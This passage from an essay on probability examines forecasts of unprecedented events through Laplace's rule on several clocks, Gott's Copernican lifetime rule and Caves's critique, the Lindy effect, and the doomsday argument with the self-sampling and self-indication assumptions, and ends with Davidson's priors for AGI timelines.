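The 5 per cent figure for people is somewhat low. A hundred years of births at the recent rate would total nearly 14 billion, which raises the figure to about 10 per cent. That change is small compared with the range of the whole table, where the same rule and the same quiet past give chances from 1 in 2,000 to 19 in 20.

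The 95 per cent can't be right, partly because it applies to every event that has never happened and that might depend on output. It gives a 95 per cent chance that some dictator's values will rule the world permanently and the same chance that a democracy's will, although at most one of these can happen. MacAskill's worry about too many hypotheses was minor at 1 in 20, when it took 21 rival events to push the total probability above 100 per cent, but at 95 per cent it takes only two.

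The rule would also have performed badly in the recent past. About 62 per cent of everything people have produced in 300,000 years dates from after 1981. Under the formula, someone in 1981 who foresaw this growth should have given a 62 per cent chance to any unprecedented event before 2025, including human extinction, permanent world government and contact with aliens. None of these happened. These examples were picked with hindsight, and a fair list drawn up in 1981 would have included things that did happen, such as the cloning of a sheep. Even so, very few people would now say that extinction by 2025 was more likely than not.

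The failure arises because, on this clock, most of history lies ahead. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, saw that under Laplace's rule, if 100 trials have gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all of the rest going the same way. He thought this result contrary to all our notions, though correctly deduced from the assumptions. The world has produced the equivalent of only 36 years of today's output and, at 3 per cent growth, will produce another 636 within a century. Even without growth, the next century would hold 100 years' worth against 36, and the chance would be 73 per cent.

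Such a short record can't rule out large hazards. If each year's worth of today's output carried a 1 per cent chance of the event, there would be a 70 per cent chance of getting through the first 36 without it, and almost no chance of getting through the next 636. Laplace's flat prior puts 99 per cent of its weight on hazards at least that large. A record of 2,000 trials without the event would nearly eliminate those hazards, so the starting weights would hardly matter. After only 36 trials the weights still matter a great deal, so most of the 95 per cent comes from an assumption that nobody would make about extinction if they thought about it directly.

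The fault is clearest under steady exponential growth. If activity has always grown at rate g, the formula gives a chance of 1 − e^(−gD) for the next D years, which is also the share of past events that fell in the last D years. This amounts to a hazard of g per year, so at 3 per cent growth every unprecedented event has a hazard of 3 per cent a year, whatever it is and however long people have gone without it. Ord derives a matching result in *The Lindy Effect*. If a hazard of unknown size is constant, or rises only as a power of time, then the longer one has survived, the longer one can expect to go on surviving. This no longer holds if the hazard rises exponentially.

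A larger α could make the output clock usable, but it would have to be enormous. To lower the chance for the next century from 95 per cent to 5 per cent, one would need to have expected, before seeing any history, a wait of about 12,000 years' worth of today's output. Someone might have good grounds for expecting such a long wait before extinction, but those grounds would then determine the forecast, and Laplace's rule would add nothing.

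The other clocks are less extreme, but none suits every event. Years are a sensible clock for extinction by asteroid, though 0.05 per cent a century is probably too high, since the fossil record lets us start counting long before the first humans. For a lock-in that depends on new technology, the suitable clocks are people, which give 5 per cent by Laplace's rule, and the logarithm of output, which gives 21 per cent. Both figures are for small α. They fall to about 0.5 and 2.4 per cent for someone who would have expected a lock-in to take ten times as much history as there has been so far.

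## Predicting how long something will last from its age

Laplace's rule requires a count of quiet trials. In 1969 the American astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at an equivalent rule using only a thing's age and the temporal Copernican principle. He was visiting Berlin as a tourist when the Wall was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the date of his visit, so he was equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's lifetime.

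He therefore had a 50 per cent chance of being in the middle half of that history. If he was at the start of the middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life was over, and it would last another three times its current age of eight years, or 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters was over, and it would last another third of its current age, or 2⅔ years. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

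The general rule follows in the same way. The future is at least Y times as long as the past if the past is at most 1/(1 + Y) of the whole, so

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y).

With Y = 1 the chance is one half, so the median remaining life equals the age. A 95 per cent range for the remaining life leaves out the first and last fortieth of the history, so it runs from 1/39 of the age to 39 times the age.

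*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993) applies this to humanity. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which gives a 95 per cent chance of lasting between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) compares this with other mammals, whose species last 2 million years on average. If humans are a typical mammal species, the range is 50,000 to 7.4 million more years. The upper limits are close, but the median is 200,000 years by Gott's rule and 1.4 million years based on the mammal record.

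### Tests on theatres, politicians and dogs

On the day the 1993 paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway, and Gott rang every theatre to ask how long each show had been open. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 had closed, all within their 95 per cent ranges. *Marisol*, which had been open for 7 days, lasted another 10, and *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, lasted another 2,663. Gott also followed the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. By July 2003, assuming none of them would stay in office past the age of 100, he could judge 312 cases, and the rule had held in 295, or 94.6 per cent.

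The ranges are very wide. When Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, the range was 3 to 4,953 more days in office. Gott could narrow it to between 226 and 2,796 days by using the record of past presidents and the constitutional limit on terms. Clinton served 2,795 more days.

The rule would pass a test of this kind on almost anything, even if it does badly in individual cases. Ord imagines estimating everyone's remaining life once a year as equal to their present age. The estimates are too low in the first half of a life and too high in the second, so half err each way, whatever the pattern of lifespans. Yet the rule gives a month-old baby an even chance of dying within a month and a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120. Gott calculates that his 95 per cent range was right for 96 per cent of the people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old.

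Predicting durations from a sample taken on a single day also requires new cases to have started at a steady rate. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) compares the theatre data to the familiar problem in labour economics of estimating how long unemployment lasts from how long currently unemployed people have been out of work. If many shows have opened recently, more than half of those sampled will be in the first half of their runs.

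A better test would check the rule separately at each age. *Weibull in the West End* (Hill, 1975) provides suitable data on 293 London shows from 1950 to 1970 that had survived at least 250 performances. Their risk of closing fell until about the thousandth performance and was constant after that. Hill's fitted curves imply the following medians.

| Performances so far | Further performances, Gott's rule | Further performances, Hill's curves |
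|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 200 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 590 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 590 |

Older shows did last longer, up to a point, but Gott's rule overestimates by a factor of about two at 500 performances and seven at 4,000. Hill's curves fit the longest run poorly. *The Mousetrap* had reached 7,519 performances by the end of 1970 and was still running. With a constant risk of closing after the thousandth performance, each of the roughly 30 shows in the sample that reached a thousand had only about a 1 in 2,100 chance of running that long.

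To test Gott's rule, the physicist Carlton Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to members of his department and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before doubling its age, and he offered odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doubling its age, so Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott told Physics World, in *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), "I don't do bets", and added that his rule was for a dog picked at random from all 24. In 2008 Caves found that all six dogs had died before doubling their ages, so he would have won every bet. This doesn't refute the claim about a random dog, but Gott knew the ages of the Wall and of humanity when he forecast how long they would last.

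### What does the age tell us?

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves mainly objects that Gott's derivation has no prior. Gott starts from the chance of finding a thing at a given age if we know its total duration, and ends with the chance of a given total duration if we know its age. That step requires us to say how likely each duration was before we learned the thing's age. Caves gives three examples in which we know these prior chances.

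- An excited atom has an average life of 20 minutes, and 15 have passed. Gott's rule gives it a 1 in 5 chance of surviving another hour. The right figure is 5 per cent, and it would be the same however long the atom had already lasted.
- A woman is celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of living past 150.
- A timer set for 30 minutes has been running for 20. Gott's rule gives an even chance that at least 20 minutes remain, when exactly 10 do.

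Caves then works out what the temporal Copernican principle does imply.

1. Let w(T) be the prior probability that the thing lasts a total time T.
2. Treat every starting date as equally likely. Most random visits would then come before the thing began or after it ended. Something that lasts ten times as long is ten times as likely to be in progress, so finding it in progress multiplies w(T) by T.
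3. For a thing in progress with total duration T, every age from 0 to T is equally likely. Learning the age therefore multiplies the probability by 1/T.
4. The two factors cancel. What remains is w(T) for durations longer than the present age, scaled up so that the probabilities add to 1.

Learning the age therefore only rules out total durations shorter than that age. Gott's rule is correct for something in progress whose age we don't know, but then it can't give a number of years. When we know the age, the rule is correct only if the prior w(T) is proportional to 1/T², which assumes that the thing has no characteristic time scale.

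Most human institutions do have a characteristic time scale. The journal *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and Gott's rule gives it an even chance of lasting another 123. Caves suggests a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. A constant hazard on that scale gives *Nature* a 13 per cent chance of lasting another 123 years, and a compromise in which the hazard falls with age gives about 30 per cent. In 2008 Caves applied Gott's rule to the Chicago Cubs, who had gone 99 years without winning baseball's World Series, and got an even chance that they would go another 99. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance of winning each year, the chance of another 99 years without a win would be 3.5 per cent.

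### Gott's reply and a partial defence

By then Gott had adopted a prior proportional to 1/T, which gives every tenfold span of durations, such as 1 to 10 years or 10 to 100, the same chance. Multiplying it by 1/T, the chance of finding the thing at its present age, gives 1/T² and hence the rule. Caves replies that this leaves out the factor of T from step 2. Including it gives 1/T, which adds up to infinity, so there is no forecast.

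Gott accepts the correction for someone who has data on how long such things last, but denies that it applies to someone who doesn't know the time scale. He assumes that durations follow an exponential distribution whose average is unknown, with every tenfold range of averages equally likely. He then gives more weight to long-lasting things, averages over all the possible time scales and gets 1/T again. This works only if finding the thing in progress is no evidence that the average is long, but in Caves's analysis it is evidence. Gott adds that a time scale may exist, but he doesn't know what it is.

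*How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) illustrates the disagreement with two prison blocks, one with two cells and the other with six. A prisoner in a cell numbered 2 has a one-half chance of being in the small block, since each block has one such cell. But if someone picks a block at random, then picks a cell in it at random, and the cell is numbered 2, the chance that it is in the small block is three quarters. Caves treats our observation like the prisoner's, giving a longer history more weight because it contains more moments. Leaving out that weight amounts to picking the history first, then a moment within it.

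The philosophers Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, partly defend Gott. They point out that a prior can describe either all things of a kind that ever exist or only those that exist now. If Gott's 1/T describes those that exist now, it already includes the extra weight for long-lasting things. By Caves's own equations, a prior of 1/T for things that exist now is the same as a prior of 1/T² for all things. The dispute is therefore about when anyone is ignorant enough to use such a prior, not about the mathematics.

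Monton and Kierland imagine that you visit a geyser park knowing nothing about geysers. Stopwatches show that one geyser has been shooting for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. You wouldn't be surprised if the first stopped while you watched, but you would be amazed if the second did. Most people would probably share this intuition. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whom they discuss, would make no prediction without data, since for all anyone knows most geysers last just over 10 years. Monton and Kierland find his position consistent but hard to maintain in practice.

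Monton and Kierland don't defend the rule's exact numbers in most real cases. Gott says not to use the rule on a marriage at the wedding, because the guests have come to see its beginning. Monton and Kierland add that it fails even for a minute-old marriage found by chance, because everyone knows roughly how long marriages last. Still, a couple married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple married for weeks. Adults, by contrast, can expect fewer remaining years the older they are. The direction depends on the prior in each case. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) called Gott's reasoning self-refuting, but Monton added a note in 2005 saying the reasoning was mostly right.

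### The Lindy effect

The Lindy effect is the tendency of older things to last longer. It occurs whenever the hazard rate falls with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found the effect in all six groups of Wikipedia content it examined, most strongly in the most volatile group. The paper attributes this to selection, since statements that survive many edits tend to be ones that editors have repeatedly approved.

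A constant and known hazard produces no Lindy effect. *Human mortality at extreme age* (2020) found such a hazard among people older than about 108, who have an even chance of surviving another year whatever their exact age.

Ord shows that a constant hazard does produce the effect if nobody knows how large it is. Suppose the hazard rate k is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum K. For a given k, the chance of surviving to age t is e^(−kt). Averaged over all values of k, the chance is

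S(t) = (1/K) ∫₀ᴷ e^(−kt) dk = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

When Kt is large, the exponential term is negligible and S(t) is close to 1/(Kt). Something that has reached age t then has about a 1/2 chance of reaching 2t, so its median remaining life is about equal to its age. More generally, its chance of reaching (1 + Y)t is about 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

This largely answers Caves's complaint about the missing prior. A survival curve that falls as 1/t corresponds to a prior of 1/T² over durations, which is the prior Caves said the rule requires. But the rule now follows from ignorance about a constant hazard, without assuming that one's own position in time is typical. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) similarly finds that Gott's arguments are flawed but that one of his conclusions is plausible and equivalent to Laplace's rule.

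Ord's derivation holds only if the hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard must be at least 1 per cent a year, for example, the median remaining life cannot exceed 69 years, however old the thing is.

The effect can survive even if the hazard rises with age. Let the hazard be k·t^β, with k again unknown. The long-run survival curve then falls as 1/t^(β+1), and the median remaining life is

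t × (2^(1/(β+1)) − 1).

If the hazard rises in proportion to age (β = 1), the median remaining lifetime is 41 per cent of the age. If it rises as the ninth power of age, the median is still 7 per cent of the age. In both cases the median is longer for older things, even though each thing gets more fragile every year.

### When the hazard grows exponentially

Ord notes that the Lindy effect disappears when the hazard grows exponentially. If the hazard at time t is k·e^(gt), where the growth rate g is known and k is unknown, the size of the ceiling can be derived in four steps.

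1. The total exposure up to time t, leaving out the factor k, is A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(gs) ds = (e^(gt) − 1)/g.
2. For a given k, the chance of surviving to t is e^(−kA(t)). Averaging over k from 0 to K gives (1 − e^(−KA))/(KA), which approaches 1/(KA) as before.
3. The median remaining life D is the time it takes for the chance of survival to halve, so the exposure must double: A(t + D) = 2A(t).
4. Solving this gives D = ln(2 − e^(−gt))/g.

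For a thing much younger than the doubling time, D is close to t, and Gott's original rule still works. As t grows, e^(−gt) vanishes and D approaches

**ln 2/g**,

which is exactly one doubling time. At 3 per cent growth a 10-year-old process has a median of 7.7 years left, a 50-year-old one has 19, a 100-year-old one has 22 and a 1,000-year-old one has 23. After the first century or so, greater age adds almost nothing.

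The estimated hazard settles at g, or 3 per cent a year, because two changes cancel out. In each doubling time the hazard per unit of k doubles, but surviving that long also doubles the total exposure, which halves the best estimate of k. If k were known, only the first change would occur, and the expected remaining life would shrink with age. This happens with human adults, whose risk of death rises roughly exponentially and is known from life tables based on millions of deaths.

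### Gott's rule on a different clock

Applying Gott's rule to accumulated activity instead of years gives the same result as Laplace's rule did. If activity has always grown at rate g, the next D years will add e^(gD) − 1 times all the activity so far, so the chance of lasting at least D more years is e^(−gD). The median remaining time is ln 2/g. The 95 per cent range runs from ln(40/39)/g to ln(40)/g, which at 3 per cent growth is about 0.8 to 123 years. The next table compares this with Gott's range for humanity and some other assumptions. The last two rows use the estimate that people have so far produced the equivalent of 36 years of today's output.

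| Clock and assumption | Median remaining | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Years, for a species 200,000 years old | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years |
| Activity, always growing at 3% | 23 years | 0.8 to 123 years |
| Activity, always growing at 1% | 69 years | 2.5 to 369 years |
| Output so far, then 3% growth | 24 years | 0.9 to 125 years |
| Output so far, then no growth | 36 years | 0.9 to 1,400 years |

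The first two rows use the same rule and neither uses any evidence about what might end humanity. The median falls from 200,000 years to 23 only because the clock has changed. (The better-known doomsday argument counts births.)

The second row would be a reasonable estimate only if each unit of output carried the same danger at every date. This is wrong for asteroids, whose danger does not depend on output. It may also be wrong for dangerous technology, since richer societies can spend more on safety. If the danger per unit of output fell by 2 per cent a year while output grew by 3 per cent, the hazard would grow at only about 1 per cent a year and the median would be 69 years. If safety improved as fast as output grew, the hazard would be constant and the Lindy effect would again apply fully.

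Growth would also have to continue for these limits to hold. At 3 per cent a year, output would multiply 40-fold by the upper limit of 123 years. If growth stopped today, the upper limit would rise to about 1,400 years, but the lower limit would barely change, because growth makes little difference within a single year.

The calculation also assumes almost complete ignorance of k. If someone had expected a wait of 12,000 years' worth of today's output, the median would be 196 years from now with output growing at 3 per cent a year. This is the same expectation that lowered Laplace's 95 per cent to 5. Raising the expected wait to over 300 times the output so far makes the median only eight times longer, because growth produces the extra output so quickly.

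The formula gives 23 years for any long-running thing whose risk is assumed to grow at 3 per cent a year, so the figure is not a forecast of when humanity will end. Even modest knowledge of the risk would justify replacing it. If people learned that a year's worth of today's output carried a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation, the chance of that happening in the next 123 years would be about 0.13 per cent, whereas Gott's rule on the activity clock gives 97.5 per cent.

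## Counting people and predicting the end of humanity

The present looks important when we count births instead of years, since about 5 per cent of all births so far came after 1981. Someone who thinks our time is special might therefore prefer to count people. But counting people also makes a long future look improbable. If humanity settles the galaxy, almost everyone who ever lives will be born after us, so we would be unusually early. Anyone who assumes we are typical should then doubt that humanity will settle the galaxy.

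This is the doomsday argument. According to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie set it out in print in 1989. In a passage Bostrom quotes, Leslie imagines humanity spreading through the galaxy and writes, "I should in that case see myself as a very unusually early human". Leslie's premise is the temporal Copernican principle, which deBoer used against people who expect either an apocalypse or a technological paradise. When time is measured by counting people, the principle still counts against a paradise with trillions of inhabitants, but it makes an apocalypse more likely, a conclusion deBoer did not want.

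### A birth rank and two totals

Someone born in 1981, like deBoer, is roughly the 111 billionth human. Suppose the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Suppose also that, based on the ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids, the smaller total has a 5 per cent chance of being right. The argument then has three steps.

1. If N people will ever live, and you are equally likely to be any of them, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/N.
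2. Your actual rank is therefore 1,000 times more likely if the total is 200 billion than if it is 200 trillion. This is the Bayes factor.
3. The prior odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, so the smaller total now has a probability of 98 per cent.

The exact rank makes no difference as long as it is below both totals. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, explains why rank matters at all. If you had forgotten your rank and then learned that it was 300 billion, you would know that the smaller total was wrong. Since a high rank would lower the probability of the smaller total, a low rank has to raise it.

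Leslie claimed only that the argument shifts the probability. Someone who had given the smaller total one chance in a million would now give it about one in a thousand. Leslie also thought that people who accepted the argument would work harder to reduce the dangers, so it need not lead to despair.

"Soon" here is measured in births. About 83 billion more births would bring the total to 200 billion. That would take some 600 years at the present rate of about 136 million a year, or just under 200 years if births grew by 1 per cent a year. Growth therefore brings the predicted end closer in years even though nothing has become more dangerous.

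Many people doubt the first step, since nobody drew us at random from anything. *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, a post on an internet forum, objects that a random draw from all humans who will ever live is not well defined until the last one has died. One commenter there imagines a shop that gives its customers numbered tickets. You get number 20, customers are arriving at an increasing rate, and you don't know when the shop closes. It seems odd to conclude from your low number that it will close soon. Another commenter replies that the number would be good evidence in a town where half of the shops close at five and the other half never close. That is true, but in that case you choose a shop at random and then receive a number in it. Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, points out that assumptions about sampling have testable consequences, so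 they are more than a matter of modesty.

### The shooting room

If each generation is r times as large as the one before, the last one contains a share of about

1 − 1/r

of everyone who has ever lived. This is the formula for athletic records again, and for generations that grow tenfold it gives 90 per cent. The formula doesn't contain the risk of extinction, so the share is the same whether each generation has a one in 36 chance of being the last or a one in a million chance.

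Leslie's shooting room illustrates the difference. *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock, 1999) describes a version in which one person enters a room and an executioner rolls two dice. On a double six, the person dies and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves unharmed and the executioner rolls again for nine new people, then 90, then 900, until a double six kills everyone in the room. When the game ends, 90 per cent of everyone who entered has died (100 per cent if it ends on the first roll), even though each person faced a risk of only 1 in 36.

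Bartha and Hitchcock sharpen the puzzle with a man called George, who is in the room, and his mother, Tracy. George thinks his risk of dying is 1 in 36. Tracy hears only that George was called and that the game has ended, and she concludes that there is a 90 per cent chance he is dead. But George already knew that the game would end, so it is hard to see what Tracy knows that he doesn't.

It helps to start with a game that has a limit. Suppose that if ten rounds pass without a double six, the last group goes free and the game stops. This takes a billion people at most. Over many such games, the results are:

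| How the game ends | Share of games | Share of all entrants | Share of these entrants who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six | 25% | 3.1% | 90% |
| Limit reached | 75% | 96.9% | 0% |

Ninety per cent of 3.1 per cent is 2.8 per cent, or 1 in 36. George and Tracy are both right, because only Tracy knows that the game ended in a double six. George is probably in one of the huge groups that go free. With a limit of 100 rounds, only 6 per cent of games would end safely, but those games would still contain 97 per cent of the entrants. George's risk is therefore 1 in 36 even when the game is almost certain to end in disaster.

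Without a limit there are no safe games to account for the 97 per cent, and the proposed solutions differ. Leslie thought that George could trust the dice only if the outcome was truly undetermined. He accepted that the same exception weakens the doomsday argument, and in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie (2008) still held that the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world. Robin Hanson (1996) disagreed. In a mailing-list message, *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, he called the game a counterexample to the doomsday argument and said that Leslie was confused about why. The game with a limit supports Hanson, because every figure in the table would be the same if the executioner had rolled all the dice a year earlier.

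*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* quotes William Eckhardt's answer that a player should not think of himself as typical until he has lost. Before the roll, he has only about a 3 per cent chance of belonging to the unlucky majority, which is the right number for George. But Eckhardt seems to let players put their chance of having lost at 90 per cent once the whole series is over. A player who knows in advance that she will come to believe this with good reason should arguably believe it already.

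Bartha and Hitchcock imagine that everyone has a secret number that decides the order in which people enter. If there are infinitely many people, the numbers can't all be equally likely, any more than the centuries of an endless future can. The chances must shrink as the numbers get larger, and Bartha and Hitchcock prove that however they shrink, George and Tracy should both say 1 in 36. But everyone then expects to have a low number, and a bookmaker who took bets from a large enough group would be sure to profit.

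They also offer a solution in which every number has the same, infinitely small, chance. Tracy's 90 per cent is then correct, and so is George's 1 in 36, because the news that he has been called cuts the chance that the game ever ends from certainty to 3.1 per cent, as in the table. It is strange that being called should tell him this. *Unbounded Expectations* adds that the solution gives the wrong answer about the next group. The dice give a 2.7 per cent chance that George survives and the group after his dies, but the solution gives 0.28 per cent. The paper concludes that the infinite expected number of players causes the conflict between the two answers. If the chance of another round is below one in ten, the expected number is finite and the conflict disappears. Since no planet can supply groups that grow tenfold for ever, the game with a limit is the better model for humanity.

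### Alexander's 7 per cent

DeBoer asks whether it would be crazy if you, of all the people who ever lived, were the one who was right that the end was near. Alexander replies that if the world ended tomorrow, everyone now alive would have been right to expect it in their lifetime, and they are 7 per cent of all the people who ever lived. The chance of being one of them is about the same as the chance of being born in North America. This is a sound reply to deBoer, because being in a position shared by 7 per cent of all people isn't much of a coincidence.

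Alexander then tentatively suggests that 7 per cent might also be the prior probability of an apocalypse in one's lifetime. He recognizes that this is a different quantity, says he doesn't know how to calculate it, and suspects that Carter's argument would help. He adds in a footnote that his own attempts to calculate it sometimes gave higher figures.

The share of people who would be right can be far higher than the risk. In the shooting room, the share is 90 per cent and the risk is under 3 per cent. The 7 per cent figure, which is the share of everyone born so far who is alive today, comes entirely from counting births and would be the same if nobody had ever built a nuclear weapon. If births stay at their present rate for another thousand years, that figure will fall to about 4 per cent, however safe or dangerous the world is then.

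To get from the share to the probability, one needs a prior chance, q, that the present generation is the last, based on what is known about the dangers. One also needs an estimate of how many people will ever live if it isn't. Let R be that number divided by the 117 billion born so far. The doomsday argument then gives

qR / (qR + 1 − q).

With q at 1 per cent, the answers are:

| Total if this generation is not the last | R | Chance that it is the last |
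|---|---|---|
| 234 billion | 2 | 2% |
| 1.17 trillion | 10 | 9% |
| 200 trillion | 1,709 | 95% |

This formula gives Alexander's 7 per cent if the total is about 870 billion, but there is no particular reason to choose that total. The present generation's share no longer appears in the formula, because it matters only in comparison with the share that generation would have in a longer history.

The shift is largest for people who think that humanity will either die out soon or last for ages. Leslie was one of them, according to Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice*. He called the next century and a half a period of grave danger, and thought that if humanity got through it, it would have an excellent chance of surviving for many thousands of years more. The shift is smaller for people who expect a steady danger in every century, because they will usually give less weight to enormous total numbers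 of people.

### Whether being born is like being called

George's summons was evidence of a large game because most people who might have been called were not. The doomsday argument depends on whether one's own birth is evidence in the same way.

The self-sampling assumption, from which MacAskill derived his prior, treats you as randomly chosen from all the observers who actually exist. On its own, it produces the doomsday shift. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is a reason to think there are many observers. To apply it in its usual form, you multiply the prior probability of each possible history by the number of people in it.

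The two effects cancel exactly. In the example with two totals, the prior odds in favour of 200 trillion people were 19 to 1. Existing at all raises them to 19,000 to 1, since the larger history has 1,000 times as many people. Having such an early birth rank then lowers them by the same factor, back to 19 to 1. The philosopher Dennis Dieks noticed this in 1992. Caves made the same correction to Gott's rule.

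In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the physicist Ken Olum defends the self-indication assumption with an example that Leslie and Bostrom also use. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By self-sampling alone, you should be 99 per cent sure of heads. Olum says 50 per cent, because before you saw your room number you should have been 99 per cent sure of tails. Leslie replies that a merely possible person can't find himself anywhere, so your existence is no evidence of how the coin landed.

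Olum compares two experiments. In one, the experimenter fills the rooms from a large pool of volunteers, and everyone agrees that someone in room 7 should say 50 per cent. In the other, she has decided in advance to include you whichever way the coin falls, and everyone agrees that you should say 99 per cent. He argues that creation must be like the first, because at most ten people could have been guaranteed a place in both outcomes, and the other 990 have no reason to think that they were. This is a good argument against anyone who thinks their own existence was inevitable, but it is weaker against Leslie, who denies that there was ever a pool.

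Garisto traces the disagreement to the same point. One's position can be a reason to favour small worlds if only one of the worlds under consideration exists, but generally not if they all exist.

Self-sampling also has consequences that are hard to accept, including one that Olum takes from Bostrom. Suppose that a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding and doing great damage, and that we firmly resolve to colonise space if it does, which would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000. By the doomsday argument, the chance of an explosion falls from 90 per cent to about 1 per cent. The same reasoning applies if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us yet. Bostrom thinks this is less bad than it looks, but Olum thinks it is ridiculous, and most readers will probably agree with Olum.

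The result under self-sampling also depends on the reference class. If the coin creates ten humans on heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails, a human in room 7 has to decide whether chimpanzees count as observers before she can work out the probability of heads. By Olum's reasoning, that probability is 50 per cent whether or not chimpanzees count.

In a passage quoted by The Low Willow (1996), another member of the mailing list, Hanson describes a variant of the shooting room that is closer to our situation because the players don't know the risk. The executioner kills either on a double six or, under the harsher rule, on any double, and the two rules are equally likely at the start. Suppose there is a limit of ten rounds and you see 90,000 people in the room, so five groups have already gone free. Someone outside who has seen the same rolls as you would take the five safe ones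 as evidence for the milder rule and give the harsher one a 32 per cent chance. You would agree if you used the self-indication assumption, but with self-sampling alone you would give the harsher rule a 73 per cent chance.

### The presumptuous philosopher

The self-indication assumption also has a serious problem, which Bostrom illustrates with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the theories of the universe down to two that fit the evidence equally well, and they are about to run an experiment to decide between them. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, by the self-indication assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Our birth rank doesn't cancel the effect, because the larger universe also contains a trillion times as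 many people with the same birth rank and the same evidence as ours.

Leslie goes further, objecting that the self-indication assumption turns any chance that the number of observers is infinite into a certainty. In 1996 Bostrom thought this problem was serious but not conclusive. In *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) reply that Olum's defence of the assumption fails, but that one can consistently reject both the assumption and the doomsday argument.

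Both assumptions therefore have absurd consequences, and nobody has found a rule that everyone accepts. For predicting human extinction, the supernova and dice cases seem to count more against self-sampling than the philosopher case counts against self-indication. They involve ordinary physical risks, and self-sampling makes the people at risk disagree with any well-informed bystander. That is a good reason not to raise one's estimate of the risk of extinction because of one's birth rank, even for someone who wouldn't use the self-indication assumption in cosmology.

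### Which results depend on the choice

The share of past inventions that fell in a given period, and the chance that the latest period holds the record, follow from rates of activity and do not require anyone to be a random sample. Alexander's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of a growth change as large as farming or industry brought does not require this either. Laplace's rule requires only a run of trials in which the event did not happen. For extinction, however, someone who accepts self-sampling alone would have to add a doomsday shift to the rule's figure.

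Kipping's factor of 1,600 against observers around the smallest stars depends on treating us as a random draw from all observers. If small stars have observers, there are far more observers in total. The self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses with more observers, would then cancel the factor, as long as the number of observers in our position were the same either way.

MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion takes an enormous future as given, so it is the same under the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions. The two assumptions differ on how likely that future is. Mogensen's figure of 1 in 77,000 came from a 10 per cent chance that the present generation is the last. With the self-indication assumption, that chance stays at 10 per cent. With self-sampling alone, it rises to near certainty if the alternative is a trillion trillion people, and the figure becomes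 1 in 7,700. We would then be ten times more likely to be among the most influential people still to live, but only because hardly anyone would come after us.

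## A full calculation: forecasting an invention from growing research effort

Laplace's rule gave absurd answers on a fast-growing clock partly because it doesn't account for how long one would have expected to wait. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, adds that expectation and works through the method for one invention, artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

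Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI research as a field. Each year she learns how much effort people put into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what chance she should have given, at the end of 2020, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

### Laplace's answer

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of research without success, and 16 more years remained. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the first of them, a 1 in 67 chance in the second if the first fails, and so on. The chance that all 16 fail is

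65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82... 

as Davidson writes it, though this product runs one factor too far. The sixteenth factor is 80/81, and everything then cancels except 65/81, or 80 per cent. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have implied in 1956 that the field's founders had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. This early optimism also carries over into the later forecast because, under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet.

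One reader replied that the founders really were optimistic. In their workshop proposal, they predicted that a carefully chosen group would make a significant advance in a single summer. Davidson doubted they would have given AGI an even chance within a year, and thought they would have been wrong to do so.

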